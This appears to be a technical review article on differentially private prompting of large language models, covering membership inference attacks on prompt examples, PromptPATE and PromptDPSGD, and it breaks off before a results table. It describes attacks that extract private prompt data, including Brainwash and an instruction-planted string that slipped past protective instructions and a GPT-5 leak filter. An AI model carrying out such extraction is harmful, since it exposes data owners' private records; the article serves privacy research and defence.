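# The CleverHans Lab's work on differentially private prompting of large language models

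## What a prompt can reveal about the examples in it

Organisations often adapt a large language model to a task by putting solved examples in its prompt, the text the model receives before each question. For example, a bank that wants to sort complaints into "fraud", "fees" and "other" could label a few old complaints and place them above each new message. The model then continues the pattern and returns a label. If the bank opens this service to outsiders, they can send any text and read the answers. They are not shown the old complaints, but those complaints affect every answer. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much the answers reveal about the examples in a prompt, and have built prompts that put a mathematical limit on how much is revealed.

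Researchers call this way of adapting a model in-context learning. The examples in the prompt show the model what to do, and its parameters do not change. The main alternative, fine-tuning, changes the parameters, usually takes more data and computing power, and requires a kind of access that many commercial providers do not offer. Prompts come in two forms. A discrete prompt is ordinary text, like the bank's complaints. A soft prompt consists of vectors of numbers that go into the model in place of words, and the organisation trains these vectors on its examples by gradient descent. A variant called a prefix adds such vectors at every layer of the model.

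Such a service has three parties. The data owner (here the bank) holds the private examples, or prompt data, the querying user sends questions, and the model provider hosts the model. The first research on the subject came from the CleverHans Lab, Nicolas Papernot's group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and treated the querying user as the adversary and the provider as trusted. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference by Haonan Duan, Adam Dziedzic, Papernot and Franziska Boenisch, gave the first attack on prompt data and two defences. In *How to prompt LLMs with private data?*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues point to a real setting with sensitive data at Epic, an American health-software company that was working with Microsoft to bring GPT-4 into the management of patient records.

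### The attack

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a record tries to tell whether it was in the private data. Learning this alone can be harmful. If every example in a prompt comes from patients with one disease, confirming that a person's record is in the prompt reveals that the person has the disease.

To attack a prompted model, the attacker takes a candidate text whose correct label they know and sends it as an ordinary query. They then read the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If it is high, they infer that the text is one of the examples in the prompt. The attack relies only on the model's tendency to be unusually confident in a label when the prompt already contains the same text with that label. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but the interface must return probabilities along with the answer.

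Duan and colleagues tried this on GPT-3 Babbage, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, with a single example in each prompt. In each trial, that example was the member and 50 random records from the same dataset were the non-members. Over 100 trials on dbpedia, a set of encyclopedia extracts sorted by topic, the attack had an average AUC of 0.84. AUC measures an attack's performance across all possible thresholds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only one member per trial, it is the share of non-members that the true example outscores, so the example in the prompt outscored about 42 of the 50 non-members on average. That is far better than chance, but about eight non-members still scored at least as high, which is why later work also reports how many members an attacker can find while misidentifying almost no non-members.

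### What a privacy guarantee would rule out

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that a procedure's output is almost equally likely whether or not any one record was in its data. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, state it for two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

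Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε bounds how far the probabilities may shift, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Smaller values mean stronger privacy.

The guarantee also holds after post-processing, so nothing anyone later does with the output can weaken it unless they go back to the private data. If the prompt itself is the output of a DP procedure, the guarantee covers every answer the model computes from it. Duan and colleagues point out that the guarantee then holds however many queries a user sends and whatever they ask.

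The value of ε is easier to interpret as a limit on an attacker's success. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker says "member". With δ near zero, the inequality implies that the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of members the attacker catches) is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of non-members wrongly labeled members). Applying the inequality to the remaining outputs, with D and D′ swapped, shows that 1 − FPR is at most e^ε times 1 − TPR. The best attack that both limits allow has a ROC curve made of two straight lines, which meet where FPR = 1/(1+e^ε) and TPR = e^ε/(1+e^ε). The area under this curve, and so the highest AUC any membership attack can reach, is e^ε/(1+e^ε).

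| ε | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0011 |
| 0.147 | 0.537 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.0027 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |

At ε = 0.147, the value in the 2023 paper's headline result, an attacker can do little better than guess at random. At ε = 8, a common setting for private training, the guarantee alone does not rule out a nearly perfect attack, though this does not mean that anyone has one.

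The same inequalities also give a lower bound on ε when an attack succeeds, and Choi and colleagues use them this way to test systems. An attack can't reach an AUC of 0.84 against any procedure with ε below about 1.66. The GPT-3 prompts had no finite ε, because a fixed prompt gives the same probabilities every time and using a different example changes them.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

In *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024), the same group, joined by Mohammad Yaghini, tested whether prompting GPT-2 leaks more than fine-tuning it. They built 1,000 four-example prompts for each dataset and kept the 50 most accurate ones that shared no data. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 until it reached roughly the same accuracy and ran the attack on both the prompted and fine-tuned models.

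| Dataset | Records used for fine-tuning | TPR at FPR 0.001: prompts | TPR at FPR 0.001: fine-tuning | TPR at FPR 0.1: prompts | TPR at FPR 0.1: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agnews (news topics) | 512 | 0.222 | 0.001 | 0.661 | 0.105 |
| cb (inference between sentences) | 16 | 0.272 | 0.051 | 0.632 | 0.325 |
| sst2 (film reviews) | 5,536 | 0.137 | 0.002 | 0.402 | 0.167 |
| trec (question types) | 32 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.221 | 0.258 |

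At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the attack identified at least five times as many members in prompts as in fine-tuned models on every dataset. The sst2 results also show that AUC can understate leakage. The average AUC was 0.72, which by the formula above requires an ε of only 0.94, but the true-positive rate of 0.137 at a false-positive rate of 0.001, taken at face value, requires an ε of about 4.9.

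The comparison has several weaknesses. Fine-tuning changed only the last layer of GPT-2 and an added classification head, so the comparison is weak evidence about methods that change the whole model. Each prompt had only four members, so an attack on one prompt could identify only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of them. This makes the averages rough, and on sst2 the standard deviation was 0.187, larger than the mean. Fine-tuning on sst2 never matched the best prompts, even with all the training data, so it had to be compared with weaker ones. On trec, the order reversed at a false-positive rate of 0.1, with fine-tuning leaking slightly more than prompting.

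The amount of data matters most. Fine-tuning used between 16 and 5,536 records where a prompt held four, and one record among thousands leaves less of a trace. *Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a similar imbalance. It compared prompts on the larger GPT-2 with trained soft prompts and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. On dbpedia, at a false-positive rate of 0.01, the attack identified 52 per cent of the examples in prompts and about 1 per cent of the records behind the other two, no better than guessing. But the prompts held 4 examples, against 300 records for LoRA and 800 for soft prompts, and Wen and colleagues attributed the gap to this difference. When they doubled the examples in the prompt to eight, the attack weakened. The warning about prompts therefore still matters to an organisation choosing a method to reach a given accuracy,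 but the experiments do not establish that a record leaks more from a prompt than from fine-tuning on equally few records.

### Averaging over many prompts

The GPT-2 paper also proposed a remedy in which the data owner runs many prompts, each with different private examples, and returns either the average of their probabilities or the label that most of them choose. Each example appears in only one prompt, so it has little effect on the result. With 50 prompts, the attack performed close to guessing on all four datasets, and 16 prompts were enough to bring its average AUC below 0.55. Accuracy also rose. On sst2, it went from an average of 0.854 with a single prompt to 0.904 with averaging and 0.908 with voting. However, each question requires one model run per prompt.

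Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this ensemble carries no formal guarantee. Suppose an attacker finds a question that makes a prompt answer "1" if it contains the candidate record and "0" otherwise. Among 50 prompts, the count of "1" answers is then one if the record is present and zero if it is not, so an interface that displays vote shares reveals whether the record is present. An interface that displays only the winner is safer, but a single example can still tip an evenly split vote. Attacks like those from 2023 do not search for such questions, so their failure against an ensemble is weak evidence of safety. The lab addressed this weakness by adding random noise to the vote, which is the basis of PromptPATE.

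### Later attacks

A provider can block the 2023 attack by returning text without probabilities, as many commercial services do. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that membership can still be inferred from the text alone. One of their attacks asks the model whether it has seen the candidate sentence before. Another sends the candidate's first three words and checks how closely the model's continuation matches the rest. A third, called Brainwash, repeatedly presents the candidate with a wrong label and counts the repetitions until the model gives that label too. This takes more repetitions if the correct version is in the prompt, so the count serves as a substitute for the hidden probability.

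With one example in the prompt, Brainwash was about 97 per cent accurate on LLaMA for two of the three datasets, where guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. On GPT-3.5, the best attack still reached about 80 per cent on trec, although asking the model directly was almost useless there. More examples generally weakened the attacks, and examples in the middle of a prompt were harder to detect than those at either end. But even with 16 examples in the prompt, on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, Brainwash was 79 per cent accurate for the last example and 73 per cent for the first. Instructing the model not to mention the examples helped only in some cases. Rewriting the model's output weakened the attack that relies on continuations but not Brainwash, which needs only a label.

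All these tests assume a fixed prompt. Many services instead search a private collection for the examples most similar to each question, which helps an attacker because a query about a record tends to pull that record into the prompt. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, exploit this by giving the model a shortened document and asking a question about it. The model can often answer if the full document is among its examples, but otherwise it has too little information. On news articles, with a small Gemma model, the attack reached an AUC of 0.887 when the attacker had only a paraphrase of each document and saw only final answers. The attack takes many queries per document and was tested only on prompts with one example. Combining answers from several prompts cut its true-positive rate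 by up to a factor of five. Adding a formal guarantee is harder here, since existing DP methods get part of their protection from choosing examples at random, and a similarity search chooses them for their closeness to the question.

Larger models sometimes leak less about the examples in their prompts. Duan and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 with 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters at similar accuracy, and the larger one leaked less on every dataset. They suspected that larger models generalise better and so treat seen and unseen examples more alike. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise found several attacks weaker on a larger Gemma model. But newer models are also much better at following instructions, which an attacker can exploit. Choi and colleagues planted a random 64-character string in a set of 20 examples half the time, then told the model to output one label if the string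 was there and another if not. This exposed the planted record completely on GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Protective instructions did not stop the attack. A filter that used GPT-5 to look for leaks in the output stopped cruder attempts to make the model print its prompt, but it did not stop this attack, because a label alone contains no leaked text to detect.

A random string is chosen to measure the worst case. An ordinary complaint might be harder to spot, but *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives reason to doubt that it is much harder. Xia, Liu and Xiong used ordinary records from standard datasets and asked Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20b directly whether each record was in the prompt. On news items, at a normal sampling temperature, the answer was yes every time the record was there and never when it was not. GPT-oss-20b and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, are the newest models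 that any of these researchers attacked.

Xia and colleagues also attacked systems whose designers claimed a DP guarantee, and found two with too little noise. One was a noisy vote with a claimed ε of 16. Its measured leakage was about 17.3, because its noise formula does not hold for large ε. The other averaged numerical representations of the model's answers, and its designers underestimated how far one record could move the average when all the examples were in a single prompt. With the noise calculated correctly, the measured leakage stayed below the claimed limit.

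## PromptPATE: a private prompt from a noisy vote

Noise can protect the examples behind a vote, but if outsiders can query the voters directly, every answer uses up some of that protection. PromptPATE, one of two methods that Duan and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by using the votes in advance to label a few hundred public texts. The best of these labelled texts then becomes an ordinary prompt, which the data owner can release. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works with closed models, which users can reach only through the provider's interface.

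### PATE

PromptPATE adapts Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a 2017 method for training classifiers. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the original method and improves it. In PATE, the data owner splits the private data into non-overlapping parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers vote on labels for public data, and the owner adds noise to the vote counts. The owner trains a new model, the student, on the public data with these labels, and releases only the student.

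As in the ensemble of GPT-2 prompts, one record can change at most one vote, which matters most when the vote is close. In a close vote, the winning label is also more likely to be wrong, so Papernot and colleagues added a test that rejects split votes. Their procedure, Confident-GNMax, has two steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ1 to the largest vote count. If the result is below a threshold T, give no answer.
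2. Otherwise, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ2 to every count and return the label with the largest result.

Confident-GNMax improved on the original PATE in a test with 250 teachers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At an ε of 2.04, the original PATE could answer 100 questions, and its student reached 98.0 per cent accuracy. Confident-GNMax answered 286 questions at an ε of 1.97, and its student reached 98.5 per cent. A model trained without privacy reached 99.2 per cent.

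### From teacher prompts to a student prompt

PromptPATE keeps this structure but trains nothing. It has four steps:

1. The data owner puts different private examples into each of many teacher prompts. Most of the GPT-3 experiments used 200 teacher prompts with one example each, all running on the same model.
2. Each teacher prompt labels the same public texts, up to 500 of them with GPT-3.
3. Confident-GNMax turns the votes on each text into a label or rejects the text.
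4. The owner tries the newly labelled texts as examples in a prompt, measures how well each one works on other newly labelled texts, and keeps the best. This is the student prompt.

PromptPATE chooses the student prompt by its accuracy on the newly labelled public texts. This adds no privacy loss, because the loss from producing those labels was already counted in the noisy votes. Using accuracy on the private data instead would reveal more about that data and add to the loss. By the same post-processing rule, the released prompt can answer any number of questions with no further privacy loss. Each question also takes one model run instead of 200.

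A student prompt with one example carries very little information from the private data. On a task with two labels, the votes determine only which of at most 500 public texts appears in the prompt and which label it has, which amounts to about ten bits. Even one bit can reveal whether someone's record was present, so the privacy guarantee has to come from the noise.

### One vote, worked through

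For the sst2 film reviews, Duan and colleagues used 200 teachers, a threshold of 180, σ1 = 1 and σ2 = 20.

Suppose the teachers vote 195 to 5 for "positive". The largest count is 15 above the threshold, or 15 standard deviations of the noise added in the first step, so the vote is practically certain to pass the test. For "negative" to win in the second step, the noise would have to overcome a lead of 190 votes. The difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28, so the probability of this is ½ erfc(190/40), or about 10⁻¹¹.

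Now suppose the vote is 110 to 90. It would need noise of +70, or 70 standard deviations, to pass the test, so Confident-GNMax rejects the text. Without the test, the second step would return the minority label about 24 per cent of the time.

### Counting the privacy cost

Papernot and colleagues add up the cost with Rényi differential privacy, a variant of DP that measures how far one record can shift the output probabilities at a chosen order λ, a number above 1. Costs at the same order simply add up. If the total at order λ is R(λ), the procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with

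ε = R(λ) + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1),

and the data owner can use whichever λ makes ε smallest.

Each answer adds at most λ/σ2² to the privacy loss, because a changed vote lowers one count and raises another, and each change contributes λ/(2σ2²). Each test adds λ/(2σ1²), because a changed vote moves the largest count by at most one. Every public text adds the loss from a test, but only texts that pass also add the loss from an answer.

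Neither paper contains the next two figures, which are calculated from these formulas and the published sst2 settings. At δ = 10⁻⁶, 500 answers alone give an ε of about 9.6. The 500 tests alone give about 370, because σ1 is so small. Duan and colleagues report an ε of 0.178 for the whole run, so their figure cannot be a worst-case bound and must depend on the votes the teachers actually cast.

PATE allows privacy loss to be calculated from the actual votes. If one label is far ahead, the probability of any other outcome is tiny, and Papernot and colleagues prove a bound on the privacy loss that shrinks towards zero with that probability. On a character-recognition task with 5,000 teachers, using the actual votes gave an ε of 0.837, compared with 10.14 under standard worst-case accounting for the same run.

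The PromptPATE figures are hard to reproduce. Papernot and colleagues often set σ1 well above σ2, because the test uses privacy budget on every question, and on MNIST they used 150 and 40. PromptPATE used 1 and 20. If the leading label on a text gets exactly 180 votes, it passes the test half the time. If changing one record lowers the count to 179, it passes only 16 per cent of the time. By the definition of DP, e^ε must then be at least 0.50/0.16, so this one test requires an ε of at least 1.1. The requirement is at least as high for any leading count from 175 to 185. A total ε of 0.178 is therefore possible only if no leading count, on up to 500 texts, fell in that range.

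Unanimous votes do not solve the problem under the 2018 formulas. When all 200 teachers agree, one test gives an ε of about 1.4 and one answer about 0.28. The Rényi privacy loss of such a vote is negligible only at low orders, where the term ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) is large. Duan and colleagues took their accounting code from Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), whose *CaPC Learning* extends PATE to let separate organisations vote without pooling their data. Duan and colleagues do not break ε down into tests and answers, and such a breakdown might explain the difference. Until someone provides one, the published values are best read as reported figures and not as established guarantees.

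An ε that depends on the votes can also reveal something about the private data, because the votes depend on that data. Papernot and colleagues therefore added noise to ε before publishing it. For MNIST, this raised the figure from 2.00 to 2.52, with added noise of standard deviation 0.385. *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) also treats these tighter guarantees as safe to release only "with additional analysis". Duan and colleagues do not mention any such step.

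Duan and colleagues also do not mention counting the choice of threshold and noise toward the privacy budget, though they say they did not tune exhaustively. The threshold was 170 for one GPT-3 dataset and 180 for the other three, and with Claude it ranged from 320 to 390 out of 400. If they picked these values by looking at the private votes, the choice also leaked a little information about the private data. The practice is common in this line of work. Choquette-Choo and colleagues searched for the largest noise that did not noticeably hurt accuracy, and Papernot and colleagues concede that tuning some constants with a full view of the data made their results somewhat optimistic.

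In the conference version of their paper, they also ran their membership attack on the student prompts, with the teachers' private examples as the members. The AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 on all four datasets, which is no better than guessing. This is reassuring but weak evidence about ε, because the attack detects only texts that are in the prompt, and a student prompt contains no private text.

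### Results on GPT-3

Duan and colleagues compared the student prompt with two baselines. In the zero-shot baseline, the model receives an instruction but no examples. In the non-private baseline, the prompt contains the best of 200 private examples. They ran the main tests on GPT-3 Babbage, then repeated the sst2 test on the larger GPT-3 Curie, and the agnews test with four examples in each prompt. The student columns show accuracy in per cent, with the reported ε in brackets.

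| Private data | Zero-shot | Student, public text from the same dataset | Student, public text from elsewhere | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2 (film reviews) | 76.3 | 88.8 (0.178) | 87.2 (0.187), imdb film reviews | 93.8 |
| agnews (news topics) | 62.0 | 71.7 (0.248) | 67.9 (0.258), arisetv news | 78.2 |
| trec (question types) | 40.7 | 52.8 (0.281) | 50.9 (0.293), qqp questions | 58.7 |
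| dbpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 44.2 | 80.3 (0.194) | 74.6 (0.203), agnews | 85.6 |
| sst2, Curie | 82.0 | 92.3 (0.147) | 92.7 (0.154), imdb film reviews | 95.2 |
| agnews, four examples | 62.0 | 73.5 (0.145) | 69.6 (0.145), arisetv news | 81.0 |

The student prompt closed between 60 and 87 per cent of the gap between the two baselines when the public text came from the same dataset, and between 36 and 81 per cent when it came from elsewhere. The most striking result was on dbpedia, where accuracy rose by 30 points even though the public text was news articles and the task was about encyclopedia entries. Accuracy there levelled off after about 100 public texts, so an owner could stop at that point and save some of the privacy budget.

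The paper's headline result does not quite match this table. In the abstract, Duan and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.7 per cent at an ε of 0.147, but their results give 92.3 per cent at 0.147 and 92.7 per cent at 0.154. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version, though it is too small to affect any conclusion.

More importantly, the evaluation has no control without private data. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so part of the student's advantage may come from seeing one solved example in the right format. As a control, the model could have labelled the public texts itself, without private examples or privacy loss, and the owner could have picked the best of those. Without that comparison, it is not clear how much of the improvement came from the private data. Duan and colleagues suggest that the teachers may agree so often because they all run on the same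 model. If so, many of the labels may reflect the model's pretraining rather than the private examples.

### Results on Claude

The Claude v1 interface returned only text, without probabilities. With this model, Duan and colleagues used 400 teachers and 200 public texts from the same dataset as the private data.

| Private data | Private examples used | Zero-shot | Student | Reported ε | Non-private |
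|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2 | 800 | 92.7 | 95.7 | 0.048 | 98.0 |
| agnews | 800 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 0.056 | 82.7 |
| trec | 1,600 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 0.068 | 82.2 |
| dbpedia | 400 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 0.042 | 93.5 |

Only trec shows a large gain. On agnews, the student prompt improved accuracy over zero-shot by 2.2 points, while an unprotected private example improved it by 10.3. The 2.2-point gain may be noise, because the researchers measured accuracy on only 300 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points at around 75 per cent accuracy.

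Claude v1 was already much better than GPT-3 Babbage without any examples, which left less for the private data to add. Duan and colleagues expected private prompts to improve as models improve. Their accuracy did rise, but the gain over using no private data shrank on all four datasets. With newer, stronger models, private data would probably add even less on standard benchmarks like these. A private prompt seems more likely to be worth using where a model cannot infer the right labels, as with a bank's own categories for complaints.

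### Limits and later methods

PromptPATE needs many private examples because the teachers' votes must outweigh the added noise. With σ2 = 20, noise almost never overturns a unanimous vote of 200 teachers. It would overturn a unanimous two-way vote about 4 per cent of the time with 50 teachers, and about 24 per cent with 20. Less noise would make the labels more accurate but weaken the privacy guarantee. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the same trade-off with images of house numbers, where their best ε was 3.50 with 150 voting parties and 1.91 with 400. An organisation with only a few dozen labelled records therefore can't get both accurate labels and strong privacy from this kind of vote.

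PromptPATE also needs public text that resembles the private data. On agnews, switching to public text from another news source lowered the score by about four points. This requirement may be a serious obstacle for specialised records such as clinical notes, because little similar text is public. One alternative, DP-FewShotGen, has the model write an example for a given label and adds noise during generation.

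The original method handles only classification. A vote works well with two or fourteen labels, but a model that writes text chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 50,000. The teachers' votes can scatter over many reasonable continuations, and every token adds to the privacy loss. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to longer text as PromptPATEGen. It borrows the private generation step of DP-ICL, a related method that holds a new noisy vote for every user's question. The teachers use this step to write outputs for public inputs, such as summaries of public dialogues. These input-output pairs go into a student prompt, so the generation adds to the privacy loss only once.

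Voting also discards each teacher's confidence. A teacher that gives a label a probability of 51 per cent counts as much as one that gives it 99 per cent. A later method, Private PoEtry, instead adds the log-probabilities that the teachers give to each possible answer, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so one teacher that gives an answer a probability near zero could outweigh all the others, which would put privacy at risk. Private PoEtry therefore clips each log-probability to a fixed range before adding it, which limits how much any one example can change the total. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 add public data, retrieve the nearest private examples for each question, or use a model's internal activations to work with images.

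## PromptDPSGD: a private prompt from noisy gradients

PromptDPSGD, the other method that Duan and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a soft prompt directly on the private examples by gradient descent, adding noise at every step to hide the effect of any one example. It needs no public text, unlike PromptPATE, which learns from the private data only through votes. As with PromptPATE, the finished prompt can answer any number of questions with no further privacy loss. But training it requires access to the model's internals, which in practice usually means using an open model.

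### The algorithm

PromptDPSGD applies DPSGD, a standard method for training with differential privacy, to the prompt instead of the model. The soft prompt P consists of s vectors, each the size of the vector that the model uses for one token. They start with random values. Training then repeats five steps T times:

1. Pick each private example with probability q to form a batch B.
2. For each example xᵢ in the batch, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt only: gᵢ = ∇_P ℓ(P, xᵢ). This tells the owner how to change each number in P to make the correct answer more likely.
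3. Cap the length of each gradient at c: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/c).
4. Add up the capped gradients, add noise and divide by the batch size: g̃ = (Σḡᵢ + z)/|B|. The noise z has an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σc for each number in P.
5. Update the prompt: P ← P − ηg̃, where η is the learning rate.

The model's own parameters never change.

Suppose the prompt has only two numbers, c and σ are both 1, and a batch has three gradients: (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.5). The first has length 5, so capping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other two are shorter than 1 and stay unchanged. The sum is (1.2, 0.3). If the noise is (−0.4, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.8, 1.0) and the average is about (0.27, 0.33). With a learning rate of 0.3, the update lowers the two numbers by 0.08 and 0.10.

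Leaving out the first example would move the capped sum by a distance of 1, about the size of the noise. Without the cap, it would move the sum by 5, and an observer could often tell whether the example was included.

With only three examples, the noise also obscures most of what the prompt should learn. Duan and colleagues therefore used batches of about 1,024, usually with c = 0.1. Gradients that point the same way add up over a large batch, while the noise in the sum stays the same size.

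Every step adds to the privacy loss, but random sampling reduces the cost because any one record misses most batches. For small enough ε, the noise must satisfy

σ ≥ k · q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where k is a constant. Longer training therefore needs more noise. Duan and colleagues print this condition with an extra factor of c. Their version is correct only if σ there means the noise itself, because rescaling the cap and all the gradients together cannot change the privacy.

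### Access, storage and mixed batches

To compute the gradient in step 2, the owner must trace the error back through every layer of the model to the prompt. This requires either access to the model's parameters or a provider that accepts vectors in place of words and returns gradients. The commercial interfaces that Duan and colleagues considered in 2023 did not support this.

The main advantage over fine-tuning is that prompts take less storage. RoBERTa-base, the model in the lab's main tests, has 125 million parameters, so a separate fine-tuned copy for each task takes about 500 MB. A soft prompt of ten tokens has under 10,000 parameters and takes about 40 KB. Because the model stays the same, a server can also process questions for several tasks in one batch, each with its own prompt.

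Such mixed batches are also possible with LoRA, though they are simpler with prompts, so Duan and colleagues go too far when they say that no form of fine-tuning allows them. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W′ = W + AB. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B together have 12,288 numbers, while W has 589,824. PrivateLoRA trains only A and B, using DPSGD. For an input x, xW′ = xW + xAB, so a server could compute xW for the whole batch and then add each request's own xAB.

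### Results on RoBERTa

Duan and colleagues compared accuracy, in per cent, on four standard tasks. They credit the full fine-tuning figures to Xuechen Li and colleagues (2022) and the PrivateLoRA figures to Da Yu and colleagues (2022). The last column comes from the appendix to Duan and colleagues' paper.

| Dataset | Soft prompt, ε = 8 | Prefix, ε = 8 | PrivateLoRA, ε = 8 | Full fine-tuning, ε = 8 | Full fine-tuning, ε = 3 |
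|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2 (film reviews) | 92.31 | 91.97 | 92.97 | 85.89 | 91.86 |
| qnli (does a sentence answer a question?) | 84.11 | 87.17 | 88.59 | 84.81 | 87.42 |
| qqp (do two questions mean the same?) | 81.52 | 82.58 | 86.26 | 86.15 | 85.56 |
| mnli (inference between sentences) | 75.15 | 80.57 | 82.92 | 83.30 | 82.99 |

The soft prompt's apparent lead of more than six points over full fine-tuning on sst2 at ε = 8 may overstate its advantage, because fine-tuning scored higher at the stricter ε = 3 than at ε = 8 on both sst2 and qnli. A model trained with ε = 3 also satisfies the guarantee for ε = 8, so fine-tuning can reach an accuracy of at least 91.86 on sst2 and 87.42 on qnli at ε = 8. The fine-tuning results for the two ε values may come from different versions of the method.

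With this correction, the soft prompt's lead on sst2 shrinks to less than half a point. Duan and colleagues' claim that prompts match fine-tuning on simple tasks still holds on sst2 and for the prefix on qnli. It fails on qnli for the soft prompt, which is 3.3 points behind. On mnli, the soft prompt trails by about eight points and the prefix by nearly three. PrivateLoRA beats both kinds of prompt on all four tasks.

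Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Duan and colleagues' appendix lists settings and accuracies for individual runs, and some of the accuracies differ from the main results. For the soft prompt on sst2 at ε = 3, they report both 90.48 and 86.35.

Duan and colleagues also appear to understate the size of their prefixes, which they put at under 100,000 parameters. They count 19,970 for sst2, where the prefix was one token long. That total fits 18,432 parameters for the token, spread over RoBERTa's 12 layers, plus 1,538 for a new output layer with two labels. At 18,432 parameters per token, the 50-token prefix in their settings for mnli would have had about 920,000, not far below PrivateLoRA's 1.2 million.

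DPSGD adds less total noise to a small prompt than to a full model, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. It is about 48σc for the 2,306 parameters that Duan and colleagues count for the sst2 soft prompt, and about 11,000σc for 125 million parameters. But full fine-tuning did at least as well on most of these tasks, so the amount of noise alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

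### A poor result on other tasks

Hanke and colleagues tested PromptDPSGD again in 2024, on RoBERTa Large at ε = 8. They used prefixes rather than soft prompts.

| Method | sst2 | trec (question types) | mpqa (sentiment) | disaster (is the text about a disaster?) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptDPSGD | 92.3 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 77.8 | 68.6 |
| PrivateLoRA | 93.6 | 93.9 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 89.3 |
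| Full fine-tuning | 93.5 | 93.7 | 88.2 | 82.2 | 89.4 |

On mpqa, which has two labels, the prefix did no better than guessing. Hanke and colleagues found no settings that made training converge on it, and they report that tuning PromptDPSGD took 50 trials of 100 epochs each. Without mpqa, the prefix still averaged 74.9 per cent, compared with 89.8 for PrivateLoRA.

Choosing settings on the private data adds to the privacy loss, as it does with PromptPATE's threshold and noise. The usual calculation of ε covers only one training run, not 50.

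Part of the gap may come from batch size. Hanke and colleagues used batches of 32 for the prefixes and 128 for the other two methods, whereas Duan and colleagues mostly used 2,048 for private training on RoBERTa Large. With smaller batches, the summed gradient tends to be smaller relative to the noise.

Another likely cause is that an untrained prefix makes the model worse before training begins. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that adding one to Pythia 1B, a small open model, raised its loss on German Wikipedia from 2.73 to 5.35. Private training has to undo this damage before it can improve on the original model. LoRA normally avoids this by starting with AB = 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

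### Longer text and larger prefixes

PromptDPSGD did much better at generating text once Hanke and colleagues enlarged the prefix. Their version, PromptDPSGDGen, uses the same algorithm with a higher learning rate and two extra layers that compute the prefix. The extra layers raise the share of trained parameters from about 0.1 per cent of the model's total to about 10 per cent.

PromptDPSGD was compared with PrivateLoRA and full fine-tuning on Pythia 1B at ε = 8. ROUGE scores measure how much of the wording a generated text shares with a reference answer.

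| Task | Measure | PromptDPSGDGen | PrivateLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues (SAMSum) | ROUGE-L | 33.7 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Finding film directors (MIT-D) | Accuracy | 89.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Finding film genres (MIT-G) | Accuracy | 69.1 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| Answering questions about documents (PFL-DocVQA) | ROUGE-1 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 70.2 |

The larger prefix came close to PrivateLoRA on the first three tasks but fell well behind on document questions. It can still share a model with other tasks, but it is no longer small or quick to train. In the 2026 benchmark, Marek and colleagues trained 130 million parameters for a prefix on Pythia 1B and only 1 million for PrivateLoRA. The prefix took 16 to 18 minutes to train, nearly as long as full fine-tuning, while PrivateLoRA took 5 to 7 minutes on most datasets.

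### How much the trained models leak

Since ε sets only an upper limit on leakage, Marek and colleagues measured actual leakage by attacking models they had adapted in four ways. They chose Pythia 1B as their main model because its pretraining text, a large collection called the Pile, is public. This let them compare private data that resembles the pretraining text (books, computer code and Enron emails from the Pile) with data that does not (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles).

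Their main attack, RMIA, compares the target model with a shadow model, which the attacker makes by adapting the same pretrained model in the same way on another part of the same private dataset. For each candidate text, the attacker divides the target model's loss by an adjusted version of the shadow model's loss. A low ratio means that the target predicts the text unusually well. The attacker then checks how often the candidate's ratio is lower than the ratio for other texts.

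The table gives the average AUC for this attack.

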